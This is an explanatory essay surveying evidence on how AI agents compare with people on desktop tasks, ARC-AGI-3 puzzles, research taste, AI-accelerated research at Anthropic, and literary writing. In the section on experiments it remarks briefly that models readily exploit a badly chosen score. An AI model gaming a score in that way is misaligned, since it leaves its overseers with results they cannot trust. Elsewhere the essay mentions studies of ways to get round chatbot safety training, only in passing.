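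Help Net Security's *macOS is becoming a proving ground for AI agents* (2026) describes MacAgentBench, a set of 676 tasks in 25 Mac applications. It is the closest thing to a direct test, though it used written instructions rather than recordings. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 39.2% of the tasks with only screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard, and 73.7% in OpenClaw, a harness that adds a command line and ready-made procedures for common tasks.

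Most of the improvement came from the recipes. On tasks that matched one, Claude in OpenClaw solved 89.4%, while a plain screenshot agent solved 55.9%, so the harness recovered about three quarters of the failures. The recipes' success doesn't rule out poor vision as a cause of the failures, because many recipes replace clicking with a command. But the command line alone can't explain the improvement, since it was also available on tasks without a recipe, where most models did worse in OpenClaw than with the plain screen.

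## Novel visual puzzles of the ARC type

An agent that fails at a desktop task may have misread the screen, lost track of its work or not known the program. The ARC puzzles make these causes easier to separate, because they need almost no outside knowledge and a researcher can present the same puzzle as a picture or as text. They are also one of the clearest cases of a gap that closed quickly. On the newest version, ARC-AGI-3, the best score in March 2026 was 0.50%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another.

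### A small puzzle in words

Each puzzle in Chollet's original set, from 2019, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Here is an invented puzzle on grids of four by four cells, all black unless stated otherwise:

- In the first pair, the top left cell is red. In the output, the whole top row is red.
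- In the second pair, the second cell of the third row is blue. In the output, the second, third and fourth cells of that row are blue.
- In the test grid, the third cell of the bottom row is green.

The answer is to turn the fourth cell of the bottom row green as well. The first pair also fits the rule "fill the whole row", but the second shows that the colour spreads only to the right. Models usually get the grids as text, with a number for each colour. The bottom row of the test is then 0 0 3 0, and the model has to answer 0 0 3 3. One wrong cell in the grid fails the attempt.

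Real puzzles are harder. People take about 30 seconds on average for a puzzle from the first set and about five minutes for one from ARC-AGI-2, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, and its puzzles often combine several rules. Scores on it rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to GPT-5.6 Sol's 92.5% in July 2026.

Practice on similar puzzles may explain part of that rise. ARC Prize believes that leading models have trained on many ARC-like tasks, whether or not their developers intended it. When it tested Gemini 3, the prompt didn't mention ARC or specify which colour each number stood for, but the model's reasoning still matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta, as ARC does.

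### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the pairs of grids with turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. The player gets no instructions on what the keys do or how to win. In one public game, the player has to discover that black pieces move together with their reflections across a mirror line, and that the goal is to cover every yellow target. The first level is an easy introduction, and later levels add elements such as a movable mirror line.

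Of the 135 games, 25 are public and anyone can play them. ARC Prize uses 55 "semi-private" games for its official tests of frontier models and keeps another 55 for a competition. The public games are easier for both people and models.

The score measures how few actions a player needs compared with people. For each level the player finishes,

level score = min(1.15, (*h*/*a*)²),

where *a* is the player's number of actions and *h* is roughly the median among the people who finished that level. An unfinished level scores zero. (The formula printed in the paper squares the cap too, but the text limits a level to 115%.) Level 1 has a weight of one, level 2 a weight of two, and so on. A game's score is the weighted average of its levels, and it cannot exceed the weighted share of levels that the player finished. The total is the average over all games.

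Suppose a game has five levels and people need 10 actions for each:

| Level | Weight | Model's actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 100% |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 25% |
| 4 | 4 | 20 | 25% |
| 5 | 5 | Did not finish | 0% |

The game's score is (1 + 2 + 0.75 + 1) ÷ 15, or 32%, although the model finished four of the five levels. Squaring the ratio lowers the scores of models that try everything until something works. It also makes weak results look weaker. A model that matched people on the first level of one game in seven, and finished nothing else, would score about 0.5% overall if those games had seven levels each.

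ARC Prize states that humans can solve 100% of the games, but a typical person doesn't finish them all. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

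### The rise in scores

These are official scores on the semi-private games in ARC Prize's Standard harness:

| Date (2026) | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The March figure reflects a later change to the scoring rules. At launch, The Decoder reported scores of 0.25% for Opus 4.6 and 0.37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the best of any model. At that time, ARC Prize compared models with the second-best of ten players and gave no extra credit for beating that person. It has since relaxed both rules, which probably explains why Opus 4.6's score doubled, though that increase is much smaller than the rise that followed.

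### One model, two harnesses

In September, ARC Prize published results for Astra in two harnesses on the same day. The model and the games were the same, so the comparison tests the effect of the harness. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* defines the Standard harness as one that carries forward notes the model chooses to keep, and the Provider Adapter harness as one that preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations.

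| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Reasoning effort made a large difference in the Standard harness and almost none in the other. The likely reason, which OpenAI described in July after studying GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores, is that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again before each move. Thinking harder each time partly made up for the loss. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, which is enough for about 40 frames at most, since each frame has 4,096 cells.

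Oddly, Astra did twice as well in the Standard harness with no reasoning as with low reasoning effort. With private reasoning switched off, it may have done more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps.

The Provider Adapter runs were also cheaper at every effort level. They used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast across the public and semi-private games that Astra solved in both harnesses.

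These results strongly support one version of the short-context explanation, that models fail when they lose their earlier thinking. They offer much less support for the idea that context windows are too small. In *VISTA*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a harness that lets a model take notes and look again at any earlier frame. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.0% on the public games with a 200,000-token window, and only 0.4 points less with a window half that size. The results also provide little evidence about learning on the job, because Astra's weights stayed fixed and the median human attempt lasted just over seven minutes.

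The Provider Adapter seems the fairer harness for comparing Astra with people, because people remember why they made their last move. The Standard harness is better for comparing different companies' models, because it gives them all the same interface. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness. Even in that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is higher than OpenAI's estimate for the average tester, and Astra was playing harder games.

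TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* rightly objects to comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from different harnesses, and admits that TNW had made this comparison itself. But its headline goes too far. OpenAI had already tested Sol with preserved reasoning and condensed conversations, though only on the public games:

| | Reasoning discarded | Reasoning preserved |
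|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private games | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Preserving the reasoning added 25 points for Sol and 37 for Astra. Astra's lead over Sol was larger than either gain, at 49 points in the first column and 62 in the second, even though Astra played the harder games. A weaker model also gains less from a very good harness. In Han and colleagues' harness, the open model GLM-5.3 Flash scored 66.9%, compared with 99.0% for Sol.

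### Fewer actions than people

In the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the typical tester on nearly every level, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found an almost all-or-nothing pattern in which a frontier model that understands how a game works usually plays about as efficiently as a person. This may be one reason scores rose so suddenly.

The testers were members of the public, so a comparison with skilled players would be more demanding. ARC Prize has recorded the fewest actions any tester needed on each level at the first attempt, which would approximate an expert's performance better than the median does. ARC Prize's caveat about fixed rules and definite goals would still apply.

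### How far the training was fitted to the games

OpenAI uses the Provider Adapter's two features, preserved reasoning and condensed conversations, in ChatGPT and its coding agent, so the adapter was probably not built around these games. In that respect it is very different from the hand-made harness that helped Claude Opus 4.6 on a familiar game but not on an unfamiliar one.

It is much harder to know whether Astra practised on similar games. ARC Prize tried to limit the benefit of such practice by making the private games differ from the public ones, so Astra's official score is better evidence than the many near-perfect scores on public games. Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building agents, claims 99.95% with Claude Opus 5, presumably on the public set, since ARC Prize doesn't release the others for general use. *Schema* (2026), whose harness has the model write programs that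 describe each game, reached 98.98% on the public set with a combination of Claude models. Han and colleagues got 100% with Opus 5, but acknowledge that the model came out after the public games and may have been trained on them.

If Astra practised on such games, its success fits the learning-signal explanation well, since a program can check immediately whether a player has won. If it didn't, its success is strong evidence against the claim that models cannot learn an unfamiliar task from little experience.

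The ability is probably not confined to ARC's grids, though the evidence from other games is indirect. In Han and colleagues' harness, GPT-5.6 Sol did better than novice players on GameWorld, a set of 34 browser games, and better than the median person on ten games from another collection, AI GameStore. OpenAI also reports that Sol beat a daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which came out after the model's knowledge cutoff. But GameWorld and AI GameStore tell the player the task or the controls, so they don't test whether a model can discover the goal for itself. A better test would give people and models new games at the same time, in a different format and without instructions.

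### Seeing or reasoning

In 2025, models had serious trouble seeing the puzzles. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, gave models 480 simple puzzles from the ConceptARC set, once as text and once as images. OpenAI's o3 solved 77.1% as text, slightly more than the 73% people solved as images. It solved only 5.6% as images, or 29.2% when it could analyse the image with Python code.

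The researchers also asked for the rule behind each answer. With images and Python, o3 stated the intended rule in 40.0% of cases, more often than it produced the right grid. It sometimes found the rule but failed to draw the result. With text, o3's scores overstated how well it understood the puzzles. About 27% of its correct answers came with a wrong or unintended rule, compared with about 7% for people, although the human data on rules is incomplete. In one puzzle that required removing the top and bottom objects, Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size and then by the number that stood for their colour, a pattern that nobody looking at the picture would notice.

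Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, had a model describe each image separately in words, so that it could not compare images at this stage. The model then tried to solve the puzzle using both the descriptions and the images. GPT-4o's success rate on small ARC-style puzzles rose from 8.05% to 20.13%. The researchers attribute about 80% of failures across their tests to perception.

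The share of failures attributed to perception probably overstates its role. Each failure was attributed to the first thing that went wrong, so if a model misread the picture and would also have missed the rule, only the perception failure was counted. When descriptions reduced the misreadings on the small puzzles, reasoning errors rose from 5 to 13 in a sample of 50. Even with the descriptions, GPT-4o failed four out of five puzzles.

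By 2026, a model could do better on these puzzles with images than with text. When Han and colleagues replaced the text grids in the official ARC-AGI-3 harness with pictures, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 47.3%. The gain may come partly from memory rather than vision. A frame takes about 4,000 tokens as text and about 308 as a picture, so the same amount of context can hold about 13 times as many frames when they are pictures. In the full VISTA harness, where the model could look up any earlier frame, text worked about as well as pictures, which would be surprising if Sol had trouble recognizing shapes in text.

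*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) argues that perception is the main limit on ARC-AGI-3. On the first level of one game, Gemini 3.1 Pro used 200 to 300 actions without winning when given numbers, but won in 12 to 24 with a picture. Banwait ran each version only once. On a harder level, the model failed with pictures alone and won in six actions after a briefing that explained what the objects did. Discovering what the objects do is most of the game, so the briefing removed much of the reasoning as well as the difficulty of seeing.

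Richer scenes are still harder for models. When Han and colleagues redrew the public games in three dimensions, the model's score in their harness fell from 99.0% to 84.1%. The model needed 20,640 actions, more than the 17,135 in the human baseline. That baseline is for the flat versions, so the test doesn't show how much the 3D view would slow people down.

### Where models may still trail people

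A visual gap is most likely to remain on tasks that require careful looking but very little reasoning. BabyVision tests basic visual skills. Han and colleagues used 39 of its questions, which ask the model to find a way through a maze or follow a line through a tangle. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 41.0% correctly in an ordinary harness and 63.2% when it could enlarge parts of the picture. Han and colleagues claim better-than-human results on the two collections of browser games, but not on BabyVision. The set of questions is small, and Astra and Opus 5.5 may do better.

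Weaker models still have trouble with the original type of puzzle. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles in November, each with ten test grids instead of the usual few. The best open model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5% of the grids. It did well when the rule depended on position, such as finding the centre (83%), and badly when it had to count (33%) or put things in order (40%).

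No model solved all ten grids in more than 24% of the puzzles. If mistakes were independent, a model with a 63.5% success rate on individual grids would fully solve only about 1% of puzzles. The errors therefore cluster in particular puzzles, probably because a model that has found the right rule can usually apply it again. Mondorf and colleagues deliberately left out closed models such as Astra, so these results don't show a gap at the frontier.

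The gap on ARC-AGI-3 also remains wide for models that have to run on a single graphics processor. In ARC Prize's competition, which gives systems nine hours to play all the hidden games without internet access, Banwait's system scored 16.53. The winner of the first stage had scored 1.21.

When ARC Prize published Astra's results, it named no successor to ARC-AGI-3 but said it was exploring how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems. Both depend heavily on choosing which problems are worth working on, and neither has a fixed goal that a player could discover by pressing keys.

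## Research taste

Research taste is the ability to judge which questions, ideas and experiments are worth pursuing before the results are in. It has at least four parts, though people tend to speak of it as a single ability. A professor can be very good at choosing questions and still let a student spend two years on a method that was never going to work. Some parts of taste are much easier to test than others.

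### The parts of taste

Choosing a question is the hardest part to test, because it can take years to find out whether an answer was worth having. Evaluators can get a quick measure by asking experts to rate proposed questions, or they can wait to see whose work other people end up using.

The part of research taste that is easiest to test is predicting which idea will work. A tester gives the model two ideas whose results came out after its training data ended and asks which did better. Each question has one right answer, and random guessing scores 50%.

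Designing a decisive experiment means finding one for which the rival explanations predict different results. Suppose a new training method produces a more accurate model, but the new run also used twice as much computing power. Repeating the run would show only that the result is stable. Running the old method with the extra computing power would show which change mattered. In general,

odds after the result = odds before × (chance of the result under explanation A ÷ its chance under explanation B).

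Suppose two explanations, A and B, start out equally likely. A result that has a 90% chance of occurring if A is true and a 10% chance if B is true raises the probability of A to 90%. If those chances are 60% and 50%, the result raises it only to about 55%, although the second experiment may cost just as much.

The last part of research taste is knowing when to drop a line of work. Suppose, for illustration, that an approach has an even chance of being sound, and that a sound approach has a 20% chance of succeeding each week. After five weeks without success, the chance that it is sound falls to about 25%, and the chance of success in the sixth week is about 5%. A new approach with the same initial odds would have a 10% chance of success in its first week, so the researcher should switch unless starting again would take a lot of time or money. To test this ability, one could show a model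 the records of real projects up to some point and ask it whether to continue.

There is little direct evidence on how well models judge when to stop. SWE-Marathon's agents often gave up on projects that could be completed, while Gowers thinks models explore too many dead ends in mathematics. These are opposite mistakes, so models may be poor at judging when to stop, but it is unclear whether they should generally give up sooner or persist longer.

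### METR's judgment tasks

Kinniment and colleagues' update of 20 November 2026 covers two of these parts fairly directly. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. A good evaluation needs a question worth asking and a measurement that would answer it, so the task involves both choosing a question and designing an experiment.

Newsroom America, summarising coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but also that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar" on this task, whereas models of a year ago were "clearly below the bar". Both can be true if the bar is a competent proposal rather than one METR would use. On that reading, models have improved a lot in a year but still haven't produced an evaluation that a specialist wants to run.

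How bad this is depends on how often METR's staff would have found proposals from experienced outside researchers useful. The staff design evaluations for a living and probably reject most of their own early ideas. It also matters whether they knew a model had written the proposals they were judging.

In the other task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America. The arguments may come from a dataset called Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, one of five tests that METR (2026) used in September to assess Opus 5.5 before its release. Rating an argument is a useful test of judgment because nobody can run an experiment to check whether the argument is good. For the same reason, human ratings are the only standard available, so a model that disagreed with the raters because it had noticed a real flaw would lose points.

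Matt Putz, who contributed to the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. This seems right to the extent that the grades depend on a few specialists, whose standards may rise as models improve.

### Two papers that the original authors rejected

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 investigate research questions and write full papers. The questions came from two papers that had not yet appeared, so the agents could not have read the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors judged the results and rejected both of the agents' papers.

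This is an almost pure example of an agent that can do the work but can't tell which work to do. Winning the original authors' approval is a demanding test, though. They had spent months on the question and had their own idea of a good answer, so an outsider who took a different but reasonable route might have disappointed them too. The study also covered only two papers, too few to show how often an agent would succeed.

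Anthropic's own assessment of a later model, Claude Opus 5.5, was similar. The model's *System Card*, dated 22 September 2026, states that it "remains far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers". Companies normally have reason to exaggerate what their models can do, but Anthropic also had reason to understate this model's abilities, because it had promised stricter security once AI sped up its research enough.

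### Training a model to predict results

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen, Si and colleagues tested whether a model can learn research judgment from the outcomes of past research. They collected pairs of ideas from conference papers, such as two methods of getting round a chatbot's safety training, and the results showing which did better. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on about 6,000 pairs and let it look up related papers, then tested it on 1,585 pairs from after its knowledge cutoff.

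On pairs of ideas about language processing, the trained system chose correctly 64.4% of the time, compared with 48.9% for human experts. Its accuracy on the full test set was 77%. OpenAI's o3, which was not trained for this task, did no better than guessing, even when it could look up the same papers. The trained system was also right 63.6% of the time on unpublished ideas, which makes it less likely that it had only learned patterns specific to published papers.

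This result is evidence against a basic limit, at least for this part of taste, because training on a few thousand examples took a model from chance performance to better than experts. It also fits the learning-signal explanation better than the missing-data explanation, because the examples showed only which idea won and contained no record of how researchers think.

The experts scored 48.9%, no better than chance, so on this test there was no human skill for a model to fall short of. Experts presumably do better on their own projects, where they know the code and have seen earlier attempts fail. The pairs also came from papers, so the test left out the work of discarding hopeless ideas, which is a large part of research taste.

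Benchmark results exist only for ideas that can be compared by a number. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses citations to compare ideas instead. The researchers trained a model to judge which of two ideas would have more impact, using about 700,000 pairs of papers from the same field and period in which one paper was cited much more than the other. They then used this model's judgments as the reward for training a second model to propose ideas.

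Citations are available in every field and require no experiments, but they measure popularity as well as quality. A paper can attract them by covering a fashionable subject or releasing a convenient dataset. A model trained to propose research that scores well on citations might become very good at suggesting what everyone is about to do anyway, which would help a researcher who wants citations more than one who wants a new idea.

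### Good ideas on paper

Quick ratings by experts are another possible learning signal, but two studies show problems with them. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto asked natural language processing researchers to rate proposals without telling them whether a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written each one. On average, the reviewers rated the AI's ideas 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84.

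For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang then had 43 researchers each carry out one of the ideas, assigned at random. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on the idea and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed. Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty and effectiveness. The AI's earlier lead disappeared, and on many measures the human ideas scored higher.

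A proposal can sound original because nobody has tried the idea, even if the reason is that it doesn't work. Reviewers who see only the proposal can't easily tell whether the idea would work. If developers trained models on such reviews, they would reward ideas that sound good, whether or not they work. METR's grades for evaluation designs have the same problem, since its staff judged only what the models proposed. A design graded "borderline" could turn out better or worse once someone ran it.

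Claude 3.5 Sonnet is more than two years old, and a current model might do much better, but the lesson about how to judge ideas doesn't depend on the model.

### Research with a score

Weak taste should matter less where a computer can score each attempt, because an agent can try an idea instead of predicting whether it will work. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that its automated researchers did well on problems with a measurable target. This is an important objection to the view that models can't do research, but somebody had already chosen the problem and the target, the parts of taste that the judgment tasks suggest models lack.

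Even when a task has a precise score, agents can fall behind people as the budget grows. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's tests on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes in 82 recorded steps. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had a model estimate the effort behind each step. Both methods gave an estimate of roughly 16 hours of work, or about $2,500, per 1% speed-up.

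METR then gave six models up to $10,000 per run to improve on a record from March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, as their apparent gains were random noise. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. At the estimated human rate, spending $10,000 would produce a gain of about 4%.

METR compares agents and people by expenditure horizon, the budget at which both achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better value only below this budget. The six horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. METR calls the human cost very uncertain. If it partly reflects the earlier, easier records, a person starting from the same record as the agent would also have gained less than 4%.

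The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas were usable in principle but that many weren't very original, though he praised one clever optimisation by GPT-5.5. His assessment suggests that the agents lacked good ideas more than the ability to carry them out. The human contributors also told METR that they had spent most of their time on things that didn't work, so their advantage in taste was that they were wrong somewhat less often than the agents.

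### METR's report on Anthropic

The strongest evidence that weak taste may not hold AI research back comes from inside Anthropic. METR studied the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its findings on 5 November. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR's main conclusion that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, although METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

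Part of the evidence is that the scores of Anthropic's models on its version of Epoch AI's capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the reason. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI*, METR's best guess is that the use of AI in research accounts for about 80% of the speed-up.

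Outsiders can't check that 80%. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the company did so because the details could help other AI developers move faster. METR admits that readers have to rely on its judgment more than they should.

The remaining evidence has other possible explanations. The philosopher Toby Ord notes that Claude Mythos came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, he gets a speed-up of about 1.4. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Anthropic's speed-up also looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models,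 so some of it may have been catching up.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the index scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic had left in. This describes METR's position fairly, but it gives outsiders no new evidence. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence because employees gave them little thought and because speeding up one person's work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

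Anthropic itself changed its position within about two months. In the September system card, it said that its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling in the pace of progress due to AI. By the time Rodriguez wrote, the company had said in a filing for its stock market listing that it had passed its own threshold of two years' progress in one year, a claim based partly on what it expected from its next models.

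Even if METR is right about the doubling, it would be little evidence about taste, because Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mostly by assisting people. In one researcher's account, people come up with the ideas and Claude helps them find out which are good. The researcher said promising directions were discovered because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks".

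A simple formula shows how far such help could go. If human judgment takes up a share *s* of the time that research needs, and AI does everything else *k* times as fast, then

speed-up = 1 ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*).

If judgment takes 40% of research time and AI makes the rest five times as fast, research goes 1.9 times as fast, even though the AI contributes no judgment. Making the AI another ten times faster would raise the speed-up only to 2.4, and it could never exceed 2.5. The 40% is invented, and people might also learn to make decisions faster. Still, a speed-up well above two would be much better evidence than a doubling that models had taken over some of the judgment.

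METR found no sign of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, though it isn't confident of this, and Anthropic removed the analysis. Rodriguez also says that, by Anthropic's count, Claude was doing about a quarter of the company's research work from start to finish in August, under human supervision. If that share keeps growing, it will no longer be reasonable to assume that people do all the judging.

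The index covers tasks that are easy to grade, so it could exaggerate progress in research. It could also miss some real progress. METR points out that improvement in models' mathematics scores has not sped up much, even as AI has begun to solve famous open problems.

### When many experiments can replace taste

Trying every idea is a sensible substitute for taste when each attempt is cheap. Suppose one in five of a good researcher's ideas works, compared with one in 20 of an agent's. Each idea costs $2,000 of the researcher's time or $50 of the agent's, and the computing power for the experiment costs the same in both cases. The next table gives the cost of finding one idea that works.

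| Computing cost per experiment | Researcher | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $10,050 | $1,200 |
| $1,000 | $15,000 | $21,000 |
| $100,000 | $510,000 | $2,001,000 |

The agent is cheaper when an experiment costs less than $600. Above that, its many failures cost more than it saves on labour. These numbers are invented too, but they suggest why the same model could be very useful for adjusting a small program but poor at choosing which large training run a company should pay for.

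Agents can cost more than this in practice. In OpenAI's November report, the median researcher's use of coding agents cost $2,400 a day at list prices, twice the cost of eight hours of work at the $150 an hour that METR assumed for the speedrun. The comparison is rough because OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models and the agents do far more than run experiments.

Poor ideas also make results less trustworthy. Say 80% of the ideas that work pass an experiment, as do 5% of those that don't. Among 100 of the researcher's ideas, 16 good ones and four bad ones pass, so 80% of the apparent successes are real. Among 100 of the agent's, four good ones and about five bad ones pass, so fewer than half are real. The agent needs a second round of more careful tests to reach the same confidence. METR had this problem on the speedrun, where it had to check the gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 before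 it could dismiss them.

Running more experiments helps less if many of the ideas being tested are duplicates. In 2024, Si and colleagues had a language model generate 4,000 ideas on each topic and found that only about 200 weren't duplicates.

When experiments are quick and the score is reliable, weak taste mostly costs money, and that cost falls as agents and computing get cheaper. A company can accept the cost to get a faster training program. But spending more can't make up for weak taste in choosing a question, because experiments can show that one program runs faster than another but not whether speed was worth working on. Models also readily exploit a badly chosen score, so a company can't easily leave the choice of score to them.

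## Literary quality

Unlike a research idea, which eventually works or fails, a short story can only be judged by what readers think of it, so any comparison between models and writers depends heavily on which readers the researchers ask. In the best experiment so far, trained readers preferred passages by human writers to passages by models that had only received instructions. When a model had also been trained on the books of the author it was imitating, the readers preferred its passages to the human writers' passages. The passages were at most 450 words long, and there is much less evidence about whole novels.

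### What expert readers object to

*Fabula*, a 2026 paper about a storytelling tool of the same name built with a community of writers, lists the usual complaints about model prose: repetition, clichés, too little nuance or subtext, and moralistic, predictable endings. Models also reuse certain images and sentence patterns, such as "It's not X, it's Y". New Statesman's *Art against the machine* (2026) quotes a story that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted in 2025 to show off a model's fiction. Its first paragraph contains a simile that sounds literary but is hard to imagine: "you can hear the constraints humming like a server farm at midnight".

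Another complaint is that models explain feelings the reader has already understood. If a widower keeps laying the table for two, the story doesn't need to add that he misses his wife.

Better phrasing would not remove all the faults of AI fiction. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran et al., 2026) compared 10,272 published short stories with stories by five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models wrote from prompts that a model had derived from the published stories. The stories averaged nearly 5,000 words. The models spelled out their themes more and more often used tidy plots with a single thread, while the human authors wrote more morally ambiguous choices and moved around more in time. A classifier using only such narrative choices, and no stylistic features, separated human from AI stories with a score of 93.2% (macro-F1, which gives both groups equal weight). It did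 just as well on stories edited for style.

This difference doesn't show that the AI stories are worse, since plenty of good stories have one plot and run in chronological order. But a reader who has seen a hundred AI stories will probably guess how the next one ends.

### How researchers measure quality

In a blind pairwise choice, a reader picks the better of two passages without knowing who or what wrote them. This method is simple and hard to game, but it doesn't show why the reader preferred one passage or whether either is good.

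Rubric tests ask experts narrower questions about qualities such as originality and structure, but experts don't agree very well even on these. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, reports an agreement of 0.41 on one such set of tests, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Three early models also rated the same stories, and their ratings had almost no correlation with the experts' ratings.

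Professional edits give the most detail. An editor rewrites a passage, and researchers count and classify the changes. This shows exactly which sentences failed, but an editor can fix every sentence without fixing a dull plot. Edits are also expensive, so researchers have a reason to use models instead. *From Personas to Plot* (2026) had models write editorial notes on generated stories of 20 and 100 pages, then checked a sample by hand and found the notes mostly justified. Such a check can catch unjustified criticisms, but it can't show which flaws the models missed. For example, a model that tends to write tidy endings is unlikely to criticize them.

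### Trained and general readers

Trained and general readers often disagree because they want different things from a text. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) analysed five datasets with 1,471 stories and 101 annotators, and found two types of reader. One type, mostly non-experts, valued readability and rich language, while the other, mostly experts, cared more about how a story develops its theme and how its emotions change. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) found a similar split in the reasons readers wrote for their choices. General readers often said that a passage was easier to follow, while trained writers discussed the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives and the syntax. A smooth passage with no surprises can therefore please general readers and bore trained ones.

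Trained readers are better judges than general readers when comparing AI models with skilled writers, because they apply the standards that literary writers work to and that editors use to choose what to publish. General readers would be better judges if the question were about sales.

### Imitating award-winning authors

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) describes the most informative experiment. The researchers recruited 28 writers from leading American programmes for the Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the usual advanced degree in creative writing. The writers imitated 50 award-winning authors, including Han Kang, Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie, in excerpts of up to 450 words. For each excerpt, they received 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the style and a detailed account of what should happen. They earned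 $75 per excerpt and had no time limit.

GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions and samples. With three human excerpts per author, this gave 150 pairs of human and AI writing.

The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into short excerpts, had GPT-4o describe what happened in each, and trained the copy to turn each description back into the author's text. They left out the passages the human writers had been asked to recreate. Each copy wrote one excerpt, which the researchers paired with each of the three human versions, giving 90 more pairs.

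The judges were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers. Together they made 10,920 blind choices, half about overall quality and half about closeness to the author's style. An odds ratio above 1 favours the AI. The shares for prompted models in the table are calculated from the odds ratios, and the other shares are the paper's estimates.

| | Trained readers: odds ratio | Chose AI | General readers: odds ratio | Chose AI |
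|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted models, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.82 | 57% |
| Prompted models, style | 0.16 | 29% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Fine-tuned model, quality | 1.87 | 58% | 5.42 | 70% |
| Fine-tuned model, style | 8.16 | 74% | 16.65 | 80% |

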